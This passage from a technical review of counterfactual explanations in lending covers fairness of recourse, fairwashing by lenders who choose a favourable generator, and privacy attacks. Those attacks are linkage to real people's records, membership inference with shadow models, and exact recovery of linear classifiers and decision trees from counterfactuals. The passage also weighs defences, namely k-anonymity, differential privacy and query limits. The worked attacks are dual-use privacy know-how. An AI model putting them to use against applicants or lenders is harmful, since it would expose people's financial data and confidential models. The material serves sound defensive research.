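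The trick works because many searches improve a counterfactual step by step and can stop at one that is far from the best. An auditor can make the trick harder by starting the search from several points, adding small changes to the records and using more than one generator. Testing a fixed list of actions, as FACTS does, avoids this weakness, though the list might also omit the easy recourse. Methods that provably find the easiest action are safer still, but they work only for some types of classifier.

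A lender could influence an audit without training a deceptive classifier. Since the choice of generator affects the gap, the lender could run several generators and report the result that makes its decisions look fairest. An independent auditor should therefore choose the generator and have direct access to the classifier.

### Making recourse fairer

Once an audit finds a disparity, the lender can change the classifier or the explanations. Cavus and Yardimci tested three ways of adjusting the training data to make a classifier's predictions fairer. One of them, reweighting, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data. On HELOC, they used length of credit history as a stand-in for a protected trait and compared people with short and long histories. Among people who would have repaid, logistic regression originally approved the short-history group 1.33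 times as often as the long-history group, and reweighting brought this ratio to 1.00.

Making predictions fairer did not make recourse fairer. Reweighting raised the average gap in distance across all the datasets from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and resampling the groups to equal sizes raised it to 0.0125. These are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the differences between the methods were statistically significant (p = 0.002). Cavus and Yardimci recommend a third method, which duplicates or removes cases near the decision boundary, but the evidence for it is weaker. They cite smaller gaps in two other measures, the number of features changed and the margin by which counterfactuals pass the threshold, although neither measure differed significantly between the methods.

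The other approach leaves the classifier alone and builds fairness into the search for explanations. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, use reinforcement learning to produce a list of up to five actions. At each step, the program picks one feature in one action and changes its value. It then receives a reward, which for their first type of fairness is

R = C₀ · S + C₁ · N − C₂ · D − C₃ · d

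S is the average success rate of the two protected groups, N is the number of usable actions, D is the difference between the groups' success rates, and d is the average distance people have to move. The weights C₀ to C₃ determine how much each term counts. A second reward encourages an equal number of actions for each group that work for at least 60% of its members. The hybrid version aims to combine individual and group fairness by adding the two rewards.

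Ezzeddine and colleagues say that individual fairness means giving similar people similar explanations, but they measure the share of people who can find an action on the list that works for them, which is the same as micro-effectiveness. Similar people will often choose the same action from a short list, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

They tested the method on Adult, a criminal justice dataset called SSL and a dataset about Alzheimer's disease. The table compares the individual version with the hybrid one. Each cell gives the results for the two protected groups, which are racial groups for Adult and women and men for the others:

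| Dataset | Success, individual | Success, hybrid | Distance, individual | Distance, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 91.9%, 93.1% | 96.5%, 98.6% | 0.192, 0.220 | 0.203, 0.210 |
| Adult | 97.4%, 98.5% | 97.9%, 99.1% | 0.071, 0.073 | 0.081, 0.081 |
| SSL | 92.1%, 91.8% | 92.1%, 91.8% | 0.093, 0.136 | 0.280, 0.264 |

The hybrid version produced similar success rates for both groups on every dataset. It also gave both groups the same number of actions that were effective enough. On the Alzheimer's data, it narrowed the gap in distance partly by making recourse easier for the group that had been worse off. On Adult, however, it increased distance by 11% to 14%.

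Distances increased much more on SSL. The gap between the groups fell from 0.043 to 0.016, but one group's distance tripled and the other's nearly doubled. Both groups were worse off, including the one that fairness was supposed to help. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that hybrid fairness doesn't inherently compromise the quality of explanations, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

Some of the actions would also be of little use to anyone, because the method could change features that people can't change at will. These include age at latest arrest in SSL and scores on a test of mental ability in the Alzheimer's data.

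Equal explanations can conceal an unfair classifier. Suppose the easiest recourse has a cost of 3 for women and 1 for men. A search that must give both groups the same cost can't lower it for women, so it has to give men a more distant counterfactual. The reported burden is then 3 for both groups, but the men do unnecessary work and the lender's requirements for women stay the same. Ezzeddine and colleagues recognise this danger, known as fairwashing, and first trained their classifiers to keep differences in approval rates and error rates below 10 percentage points. As the reweighting results show, a classifier can meet such a standard and still make recourse harder for one group. To detect this, an auditor would have to compute the lowest-cost recourse for each person separately, without the fairness terms.

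## What individual counterfactuals reveal about training data and the model

The comparison table by Furman and colleagues lists the privacy concerns of local explanations as "higher risk (individuals)" and those of group-wise and global ones as "minimal". It does not specify who is at risk. A counterfactual that a lender gives an applicant may expose the people whose records the lender used to train the classifier. It may also expose the applicant or give a competitor the means to copy the classifier.

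Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, eight of which involve counterfactuals. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, because the risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it and what the attacker already knows. They also argue that a fair test compares an attacker who has the explanation with one who has only the decision, because the decision alone also leaks some information.

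### Matching a counterfactual to a real person

What-If and similar methods produce instance-based counterfactuals, which copy the record of a similar approved person. This makes them plausible but puts one person's data into another person's explanation. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) showed how an applicant could exploit this in an "explanation linkage attack".

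Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, gives the example of Lisa, who is 21 and single, lives in Brussels, and earns $50,000. A lender refuses her credit. The most similar approved record belongs to Fiona, who is 24 and single, lives in Antwerp, and earns $60,000. The lender tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. If Lisa knows that Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data, she learns Fiona's income. She can also infer that Fiona is single, because the explanation does not mention a change in relationship status.

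The lender had removed names from its data, but age, sex and city together were enough to identify Fiona. Privacy researchers call such features quasi-identifiers. In six datasets that Goethals examined, the share of people with a unique combination ranged from 3% in the Adult income data to 84% in a German credit dataset. The German figure is based on an attacker who knows each person's age, job, housing and property. The attacker must also know who is in the data, which would be hard for an outsider to find out about a bank's customers.

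The risk depends on whether a method copies whole records. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks Against Synthetic Data*, counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual. These are the averages for four methods:

| Dataset | Nearest stored record | NICE | DiCE | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
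| ACS Income | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
| HELOC | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues alter the applicant's own record, and they almost never reproduced anyone else's. NICE copies values from a real record only until the decision changes, so with HELOC's 23 features it hardly ever produced a complete copy. Even a single copied value could still be revealing, however. The high averages on COMPAS mean that several people share the same record, which makes it harder to tell whose it is. The "higher risk" rating therefore fits methods that copy unusual people's records much better than it fits local explanations in general.

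### Inferring membership from a distance

An attacker who already has someone's record may want to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with HIV, finding that the record was included would reveal that the person has HIV. For a lender's classifier, the same finding might reveal only that the person once applied for credit.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a membership inference attack that needs only one counterfactual per person. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a classifier learns from, so a training record is likely to be farther from its counterfactual than a similar record the classifier has never seen. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that someone was in the training data if this distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

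A single threshold is crude, because Ruth is farther from approval than Peter whether or not the lender trained its classifier on her record. A more refined attack considers whether the distance is unusual for that particular person. It uses the likelihood ratio

Λ = Pr[c(x, x′) | x ∈ D] / Pr[c(x, x′) | x ∉ D]

where x is the person's record, x′ is its counterfactual, c is the distance between them and D is the training data. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data.

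Estimating the numerator would mean training new classifiers for every person the attacker wants to test. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the denominator. The attacker trains several "shadow" classifiers on similar data that does not include the person, finds the person's counterfactual for each one, and fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of the distances. Suppose these logarithms have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for Ruth. Only about 1% of classifiers trained without her record would give a distance above 2.0. If the lender's counterfactual is at a distance of 2.2, the attacker guesses that her record was in the training data.

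Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 records from each of three datasets. They trained a neural network on half of the records and gave the attacker the other half. The table shows two measures. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training, so random guessing would score 0.5. The percentage is the share of training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the records not used in training, so random guessing would score 1%.

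| Dataset | Wachter and colleagues | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.499, 1.6% | 0.510, 1.0% | 0.507, 1.3% |
| HELOC | 0.583, 1.4% | 0.503, 3.7% | 0.679, 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.505, 1.1% | 0.505, 1.6% | No counterfactuals found |

The attack was barely better than guessing on Adult and Diabetes, a dataset of hospital patients. It did best on HELOC when a generative model produced the counterfactuals, but only because Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the rule and flagged short distances instead of long ones. They suggest that a generative model tends to create records close to its training data, which brings training records closer to their counterfactuals. An attacker would need to know how the lender generates its explanations to choose the right rule, and the researchers assume the attacker has this knowledge.

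Leakage grew with the number of features. A larger neural network did not help the attack on artificial data with 50 features, but it helped a great deal with 150 features. All three real datasets have fewer than 50 features, so a lender that uses hundreds might be more exposed than these results suggest. Oksuz and colleagues also describe a study led by Ezzeddine that used recordings of brain activity, in which adding counterfactuals raised a membership attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

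To use the distance attack on a lender, an attacker would need a counterfactual for another person's exact record. Unless they stole that person's explanation, they would probably have to apply in the person's name, which identity checks make difficult.

### Attacking a collection of counterfactuals

Babaei and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to contact the lender. Their attacker has counterfactuals that the lender gave to other people, and 500 comparison records from the same population. The attack treats the counterfactuals like synthetic data, the artificial records that organisations sometimes publish in place of real ones. If the training data influenced the counterfactuals, more of them should lie near training records than would be expected from the comparison records.

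One way to test this is to find the records closest to the target and divide the number of counterfactuals among them by the number of comparison records. If the attacker starts with equal numbers of both and finds 14 counterfactuals and six comparison records, the ratio is 2.3, which suggests that the target was in the training data. Babaei and colleagues combined six attacks based on distances, densities and similar measures, because none worked best on every dataset. These are the results in the same format as before:

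| Dataset | Nearest stored record | NICE | DiCE | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.624, 1.2% | 0.615, 1.1% | 0.602, 1.9% | 0.694, 2.9% |
| HELOC | 0.534, 4.7% | 0.515, 1.9% | 0.491, 0.9% | 0.495, 0.9% |
| Adult | 0.509, 3.1% | 0.514, 1.7% | 0.512, 1.1% | 0.513, 0.7% |
| ACS Income | 0.510, 1.7% | 0.511, 1.5% | 0.505, 1.8% | 0.513, 1.3% |

The AUC reached 0.69 on COMPAS, the smallest dataset, but stayed close to 0.5 on the others. Babaei and colleagues conclude that instance-based counterfactuals leak more than perturbation-based ones, whose results are close to random guessing. However, their highest AUC is for the perturbation-based method of Wachter and colleagues.

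The way the researchers chose the outsiders may explain part of the COMPAS result. To make sure no outsider was in the training data, they removed anyone whose record matched a training record. Many people in COMPAS have identical records, so the remaining outsiders would mostly have had unusual ones. An attack could then score well just by flagging common records, without detecting anything about training. This would also help explain the high score for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Its counterfactuals were almost identical to the records of the people who asked for them, and those people were not in the training data.

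The percentages support the conclusion about copied records better than the AUCs do. With the nearest stored record on HELOC, the attack found 4.7% of training records at a 1% false positive rate, despite an AUC of 0.534. An attacker who knew that the lender copied whole records could do better by looking for exact matches.

Babaei and colleagues also ran the older distance attack, using the likelihood ratio. It was no better on the three larger datasets, with AUCs of 0.471 to 0.506. They report that their own attack was stronger in nearly all settings, but the comparison is uncertain. Their description of the distance attack, like the algorithm printed by Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels people with unusually long distances as outsiders, which is the opposite of the rule in the original paper's text. If their program did the same, an AUC below 0.5 could reflect a weak signal scored in the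 wrong direction. Reversing the HELOC scores would give AUCs of 0.518 to 0.529, compared with an average of 0.509 for the new attack. A reversed rule can't explain all the results, though, because the distance attack reached 0.652 on COMPAS with DiCE.

### How often the attacker would be right

In these experiments, half of the people the attacker tested were in the training data. The same attack would be much less reliable if few of them were. Consider the COMPAS result in which the attack found 2.9% of training records and wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders. The table shows what would happen if the attacker tested 10,000 people:

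| | Half in the training data | One in 100 in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 145 | 2.9 |
| Outsiders | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 99 |
| *Share of flags that are right* | *74%* | *3%* |

Being flagged multiplies the odds that someone was in the training data by 2.9. This raises even odds to nearly 3 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 to only about 3 to 99. With the strongest HELOC result of Pawelczyk and colleagues, 84% of flags would be right starting from even odds, and 5% starting from 1 to 99. Most flags would therefore be wrong for an attacker who tests strangers at random. An attacker who already knows that a neighbour borrowed from a small lender starts with much better odds, but has less left to learn.

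Averages can also hide the greater risk that some people face. Oksuz and colleagues note that unusual records repeatedly show more leakage under membership attacks, so an attack that is nearly useless on most people may still be reliable on a few.

### What the applicant gives away

Anyone who reads in Ruth's explanation that she would have got the loan with a debt of £1,000 instead of £6,000 learns how much she owes. If the lender left out her current debt and wrote only that it would approve an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £1,000, the letter would still reveal her income, because the nearest counterfactual leaves most features unchanged.

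The closer a counterfactual is to the applicant, the more it reveals about them. In the COMPAS experiments, the average distance between counterfactual and applicant was 0.014 for the method of Wachter and colleagues and 0.824 for DiCE. Anyone who stole a collection of the closer counterfactuals would nearly have a copy of the applicants' records, without needing an inference attack.

Measures that protect training data do not help here, because the applicant's record may not be in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating the explanation itself as sensitive by encrypting it, restricting access to it and limiting how long an organisation keeps it. These measures do not make the explanation less useful to the applicant, but they cannot protect it once the applicant shares it.

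### Rebuilding the classifier

A lender may also want to keep its classifier secret from competitors and from people who would manipulate their applications. Model extraction, which produces a copy of the classifier, directly threatens this confidentiality rather than anyone's privacy. But an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on the training data without sending the lender more queries.

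For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can be enough. Suppose a classifier uses two features and refuses an applicant at (2, 2). The nearest counterfactual, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, is (4, 4). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The boundary must therefore pass through (4, 4) at a right angle to the change of (2, 2), and only one line does:

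x₁ + x₂ = 8

The attacker now knows the classifier's decision for everyone. It would refuse someone at (1, 6) and approve someone at (7, 2). With more features, the boundary consists of all points z for which

(x′ − x) · (z − x′) = 0

so one counterfactual still reveals all of it. With this distance, the change is a multiple of the classifier's weights, as the formula in *GLOBE-CE* implies, so its direction also reveals the relative importance of every feature.

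This works only if the counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary, the distance is an ordinary straight-line distance on a scale the attacker knows, and the method can change every feature freely. Ruth's lender uses a distance that concentrates the change in one feature, so her counterfactual gives one point on the boundary but not its slope. In thousands of pounds, this point is an income of 30 and a debt of 1. Carol's counterfactual gives another, with an income of 27 and no debt. Only one straight line passes through both:

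income − 3 × debt = 27

Two refused applicants could therefore work out the lender's entire rule by comparing their letters, if they knew the rule was linear and used only these features. Working out a linear classifier with 23 features would generally take 23 such points.

Decision trees are also vulnerable, because each nearest counterfactual lies at one of the tree's thresholds. At the college that admits anyone with at least 10 in either subject, Ella's counterfactual reveals the maths threshold and Tom's the language threshold. An attacker would need more queries to check that there are no other rules. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a method by Khouna and colleagues recovers decision trees and random forests exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier attack that did not use counterfactuals.

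For other classifiers, the attacker can usually make only an approximate copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) introduced a general way to do this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. The attacker submits records, collects the classifier's decisions and counterfactuals, and trains a new classifier on both, which gives it examples from each side of the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues measure success by fidelity, the share of cases in which the copy and the original make the same decision.

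According to Oksuz and colleagues, this attack achieved a fidelity of about 93% on Adult with 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each feature value was but not how the features were related, yet the attack could still beat a conventional one that used eight times as many decisions and full knowledge of the data. The 93% fidelity is less impressive because most people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted the lower income would agree with the original most of the time.

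Offering several counterfactuals per applicant made the copies better, as Barocas and colleagues had warned it might. Another method, DualCF, improves copies by using the counterfactual of a counterfactual. Ruth's score is £12,000, and her counterfactual, which would be approved, has a score of £27,000. A copy trained on these two examples might put the boundary halfway between them, at £19,500. Asking what would get the approved record refused gives an example just below £27,000, so the copy can place the boundary almost exactly.

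The evidence for model extraction is stronger than for membership inference, especially for linear classifiers and trees, which can be copied exactly. A lender that gives precise local explanations risks revealing its decision rule to applicants.

### Making explanations less precise

A lender can protect Fiona by describing her less precisely. Goethals and colleagues proposed making each counterfactual k-anonymous, so that its quasi-identifiers fit at least k people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, works as follows:

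1. Check whether at least k people share the counterfactual's quasi-identifiers.
2. If not, choose at random from a short list of similar people with the desired decision, and widen the description to include that person.
3. Repeat until the description fits at least k people.
4. Try small changes to the description, keeping any that improve it without breaking k-anonymity.
5. Run the whole process several times and keep the best result.

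In the example, the algorithm adds Gina, a 27-year-old woman from Antwerp. The explanation then describes a woman aged 24 to 27 from Antwerp, which also fits 26-year-old Ingrid. Lisa can no longer tell which of the three women the explanation came from.

This makes the advice less reliable. In Goethals's example, the classifier would approve someone with the stated income and relationship status at 24 or 25 but not at 26 or 27, so only half of the combinations in the explanation would get Lisa the credit. Goethals calls this share the explanation's pureness and estimates it by testing 100 random combinations.

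The alternative is to anonymise all the records before choosing counterfactuals. The table compares the two approaches with k = 10. Information loss measures how wide the published ranges are compared with the full range of each quasi-identifier.

| Dataset | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, all records | Information loss, CF-K | Information loss, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% | 16.0% |
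| Contraceptive use | 93.2% | 69.2% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| German Credit | 98.5% | 90.5% | 21.4% | 59.6% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Hospital costs | 91.4% | 63.8% | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Informs | 85.3% | 72.4% | 10.0% | 36.3% |

CF-K did at least as well on both measures in every dataset. Some of its advantage may come from having more data. Goethals describes anonymising the test set for the comparison, whereas CF-K could draw on the larger training set, where it is easier to find ten similar people.

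CF-K is also slow, taking 4 to 32 seconds per explanation on average. At 25 seconds each, its average on the Adult dataset, 10,000 explanations would take almost three days on one computer. The loss of quality is greater for minority groups, because fewer people resemble them. A lender that protected everyone equally could therefore give minorities worse advice.

K-anonymity also does not guarantee that private information stays private. Fiona and Ingrid both earn $60,000 and are single. If Lisa assumed the same about any of the three women, she would be right two times out of three. If Gina had the same income and relationship status, Lisa would learn both facts about all of them. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, found this kind of weakness on German Credit, where DiCE's counterfactuals did well on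 k-anonymity but many groups of matching records had only one value for a sensitive feature.

Vo and colleagues instead make the feature values coarser. They divide each numerical feature into ranges of equal width, then train a neural network to choose which features to change and which ranges to move them to. Precise numbers make people easier to identify. They cite an attack on anonymised Netflix data that succeeded 68% of the time using only the exact ratings and dates for two films.

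Their method had the lowest re-identification risk of those they tested, and all its counterfactuals were valid on four datasets, but they checked validity at the midpoint of each range. Suppose Ruth's lender told her to reduce her debt to between £0 and £2,000. The midpoint, £1,000, would get her the loan, but a debt of £1,500 would leave her score at £25,500, and she would still be refused. The lender could avoid this by checking the worst value in each range, though it might then have to ask for a larger change.

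The method also changed more features, about 54% on the Adult dataset compared with 11% for the random version of DiCE. Some of this difference arises because the method is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, so privacy protection does not explain all of it.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. It requires

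Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. M is the process that produces the result, which must involve some randomness, and ε sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Pawelczyk and colleagues use this to limit membership attacks. They prove that the average of an attacker's true positive and true negative rates can be at most

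1/2 + (1 − e^−ε) / 2

which is 70% for ε = 0.5 and 82% for ε = 1. The definition also gives a more useful limit for attackers who want few false accusations. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can find at most 2.7% of training records. This is only slightly below the 2.9% that Babaei and colleagues reached on COMPAS without any such protection. A real attack may do much worse than the limit allows, but the guarantee itself is modest.

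Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, tested two ways of adding the protection. The first was to train the classifier with differential privacy. On HELOC, this reduced its accuracy on new cases from 85% to 53% with ε = 0.5 and to 56% with ε = 1. That is little better than a coin toss, so the classifier's explanations are of little value. However, they trained it on only 5,000 records, and differential privacy usually reduces accuracy less with more data.

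The other method, Laplace Recourse, leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds random noise to the classifier's estimate of each applicant's chance of approval, then uses the noisy estimate to calculate how much the applicant's details have to change. Both methods brought the membership attacks close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. Huang and colleagues consider Laplace Recourse more promising because the classifier stays accurate.

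However, the advice can become useless. With ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 1, while the estimate can only be between 0 and 1. For an applicant with an estimate of 0.3, the noisy value falls outside this range about 62% of the time, and the method replaces it with 0 or 1. About 41% of the time, the noisy estimate exceeds 0.5, as if the lender had already approved the applicant. Even if noise only raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, the counterfactual covers less than half the distance to the boundary, so someone who followed it would still be refused.

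Huang and colleagues found that distances became more accurate with ε between 5 and 20. But with ε = 10, one record could make a result 22,000 times as likely, so the limit on each record's influence is very weak.

The privacy proof also has a gap. It covers the noisy estimate, but the method then calculates the counterfactual from the classifier's original weights. Those weights depend on the training data, and the direction of the counterfactual reveals the weights' exact proportions. The method therefore does not provide the claimed privacy guarantee, and a competitor can still learn the slope of the boundary.

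Training the classifier with differential privacy avoids this gap as long as the explanation uses only the classifier. It would not protect Fiona if the lender then copied her record from the original data. Oksuz and colleagues add that it does not protect the applicant's own record or prevent someone from copying the classifier. But they cite evidence that a differentially private generator can make counterfactuals less useful for extraction while keeping some of their value to applicants.

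### Limiting and hiding queries

Giving each applicant only one counterfactual would make a complex classifier slower to copy, but applicants would lose the choice between several options. It would not stop the attacks that need one exact counterfactual, or prevent Ruth and Carol from comparing their letters. Oksuz and colleagues note that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, and that an attack with few queries can look like normal use. Babaei and colleagues suggest giving out typical approved profiles instead of individual counterfactuals, which would make a shared explanation part of the defence.

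None of this hides the applicant's data from the lender. Private counterfactual retrieval aims to do so by letting people look up a counterfactual without revealing their own record. *What If, But Privately* (2025) addresses this problem, and *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024) covers the case where some features cannot change.

A simple scheme with two servers shows how such a search is possible. Suppose both servers store the records of approved applicants, and Ruth wants to know how far she is from each one. She adds a random number to each of her features, sends the totals to one server and sends the random numbers to the other. If her record is (30, 6) and her random numbers are 57 and 11, one server receives (87, 17) and the other receives (57, 11). For a stored record of (33, 2), each server multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

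- The first server returns 87 × 33 + 17 × 2 = 2,905.
- The second server returns 57 × 33 + 11 × 2 = 1,903.

The difference, 1,002, is what Ruth would have got by multiplying her features by the stored record's. If the servers also send the sum of the squares of the stored features, 1,093, she can calculate the squared distance as 936 − 2 × 1,002 + 1,093 = 25. In a real system, the arithmetic would wrap around at a large number, so neither server could learn anything about her record from what it received.

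The protection fails if the two servers share what they receive. The scheme also exposes the people whose records the servers store, because Ruth learns her distance from each of them. If she retrieves the closest record, she has an instance-based counterfactual and could try to identify the person it describes, as Lisa did with Fiona. Ruth's lender already has her data from her application, so private retrieval would be more useful to someone who wants a counterfactual before applying.

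## Whether group-wise and global explanations protect privacy

Furman and colleagues rate the privacy concerns of group-wise and global explanations as "minimal", but they give no reason and none of their experiments measures privacy. The rating probably rests on an argument like this:

1. A shared explanation depends on many people's records.
2. Changing one person's record therefore changes the explanation very little.
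3. The explanation therefore reveals very little about any one person.

### How group size protects people

The argument applies well to an action's effectiveness. Suppose "repay £5,000" works for 700 of 1,000 refused applicants. Changing one person's record can change that count by at most one, and so the effectiveness by at most 0.001. In a group of ten, one record can change the effectiveness by 0.1.

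Differential privacy converts this limit into an amount of random noise. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with scale

b = 1 / (n · ε)

Here n is the number of people in the group, which the lender treats as public, and ε is the strength of the protection. The scale is also the average size of the noise. With ε = 1, the noise is as follows:

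| People in the group | Noise scale | Range containing 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | ±0.3 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.01 | ±3 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.1 | ±30 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | ±300 percentage points |

If the effectiveness is 70%, the published figure would stay close to 70% for a group of 1,000, but could easily be 45% or 95% for a group of ten. The last row uses the same amount of noise that made the individual advice of Huang and colleagues so unreliable.

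This noise protects the refused people whom the lender counts, but not the people whose records it used to train the classifier. One training record could shift the decision boundary and change the result for many members of the group. To protect both, the lender would also have to train the classifier with differential privacy.

### Choosing the groups and actions

The lender has to choose a group and an action before it can publish how effective the action is for that group, and it usually uses people's records to choose. One person's record could determine which of two actions comes out ahead, so the choices need protection too. Privacy losses from the choices and the published effectiveness add up, so if the lender splits a total of ε = 1 equally between them, the noise scale for the effectiveness doubles to 0.002 for 1,000 people and 0.2 for ten.

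Publishing the effectiveness of every candidate action would require far more noise. With 1,000 candidates, each figure would get ε = 0.001, and the noise scale would be 1 even for a group of 1,000 people. The lender can instead add noise to each result privately and publish only the name of the winning action. The privacy loss then doesn't grow with the number of candidates, although with a longer list, a poor action is more likely to win because of the noise.

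Forming groups raises the same problem, because a decision tree that divides people according to their records uses up some of the privacy budget at each split. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) studies trees that avoid this by splitting at random, without using any records. The trees expose only the majority class at the end of each branch. Anything the analyst calculates from them has the same protection, as long as the calculation doesn't use the private data again.

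A lender could similarly group people by fixed age band or region and use the whole budget for the actions. But such groups would often combine people who need different changes, as the groups of women and men did at Ruth's lender.

Another approach protects the shared directions themselves. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) presents a method that gives each cluster of people a direction of change, and reports that these directions can satisfy differential privacy under mild assumptions. Using too many clusters may leave some people without a successful path to approval, so very small groups can be bad for recourse as well as privacy.

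### Shared explanations that depend on one person

The first step of the argument fails for a group of one, because its explanation is a local explanation. It can also fail for larger groups. Ruth's lender tells all four applicants to earn £15,000 more only because Ruth needs that much. Without her, the others would be told to earn £12,000 more. Anyone who knows the lender's threshold and that Ruth is furthest from approval can work out that her score is £12,000.

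A larger group doesn't necessarily protect privacy better. Removing one person from a large group barely changes the share of people for whom a given action works, but it may change which action is chosen. Suppose 99 college applicants are one mark short and one is ten marks short. If the shared action must work for everyone, the college would recommend a ten-mark increase, but only because of that one person. If the action had to work for only 95% of applicants, the college would recommend one mark with or without that person.

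A shared direction can also reveal personal information if the lender publishes everyone's magnitudes. If the direction is "earn £1,000 more", subtracting a person's magnitude from the threshold of 27 gives their exact score in thousands of pounds. Ruth's score, for example, is 27 − 15 = 12. The lender can avoid this by telling each applicant only their own magnitude.

Some methods give several people the same destination, which is a real person's record. In their audit, Fragkathoulas and colleagues needed nine approved records to give every refused woman in the Adult data a feasible destination. A lender that published such records would expose nine people to the same kind of linkage attack as Fiona, except that anyone could attempt it. Replacing exact values with wider ranges, as Vo and colleagues do, would reduce the risk.

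### Groups in which everyone has the same result

Even when no single record affects the explanation much, a reader can apply what it reveals about a group to a member of that group. Suppose the lender reports that it refused all 1,000 applicants who earned less than £20,000 and owed more than £5,000. Anyone who knows that a neighbour applied and fits this description learns that the lender refused the neighbour.

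Differential privacy does not prevent this. Noise with a scale of 0.001 would leave the reported refusal rate close to 100%, and the lender would have reported almost the same rate without the neighbour's record. The guarantee limits only what a person's own record adds to the published result, so a reader can still infer things about that person from other people's records. The third step of the argument therefore does not follow from the second.

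Effectiveness figures can reveal more about a person than the fact that they were refused. Suppose the lender reports that repaying £4,000 works for half of Ruth and Peter's group and repaying £5,000 works for everyone in it. Peter knows from his own letter that £4,000 is enough for him, so it can't be enough for Ruth. He can then work out that her score is at least £12,000 but below £15,000.

In the COMPAS audit by Kavouras and colleagues, reducing a felony charge to a misdemeanour did not change the prediction for any of the 33 African-American men in one subgroup. Anyone who knew that a particular man was in this subgroup would learn that a lesser charge would not have changed his prediction.

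The features used to describe a group also affect privacy. Rawal and Lakkaraju describe a loan manager who asks how recourse differs between foreign workers and other applicants. The manager may already have access to the applicants' records, but their neighbours and employers could also read a public summary. The method's 1% minimum for common combinations of features gives little protection, since 1% of 1,000 records is only ten people.

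A lender could set a higher minimum group size and refuse to publish rates of exactly 0% or 100%. These rules would make inferences about individuals less certain, but they could also hide the groups an auditor most needs to find, those in which nobody has recourse.

### Comparing several releases

Comparing two releases that each seem harmless can reveal one person's result. Suppose the lender reports in June that an action works for 75% of a group of 40. One more person joins in July, and the lender reports 73.2% for the group of 41. In both months the action works for 30 people, so it doesn't work for the newcomer.

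Noise can hide this difference, but each release uses more of the privacy budget. A lender that published figures every month with ε = 1 would reach a total ε of 12 after a year. One person's record could then make a set of results up to about 163,000 times as likely. To keep the yearly total at 1, the lender would have to increase the monthly noise scale to 0.012 for a group of 1,000 and 1.2 for a group of ten, which would make the small group's figures useless.

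Oksuz and colleagues also warn that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations. If the group and its results stay the same but the lender adds new noise each time, attackers can average the releases to remove much of the noise. The lender should therefore reuse the same noisy figure until the underlying data changes.

Releasing many figures at once creates a similar risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) cites a successful 2008 membership attack on combined genetic data that the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations had released. Each person barely affected any single published frequency, but the attack compared a person's genetic variants with a very large number of frequencies.

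A fairness audit of thousands of overlapping subgroups also contains many rates that depend on the same people. If each person's record affected 100 of the published rates, and the lender divided ε = 1 equally among those rates, the noise scale for a subgroup of 1,000 people would be 0.1 instead of 0.001.

### What a public explanation reveals about the classifier

A shared explanation can reveal more about the classifier than one person's counterfactual. Ella's counterfactual reveals only her college's maths threshold, but a public rule set that read "reach 10 in maths or 10 in language" would reveal the whole classifier. This can happen with real methods too, since the rules from AReS exactly matched the handwritten bail classifier in Rawal and Lakkaraju's user study.

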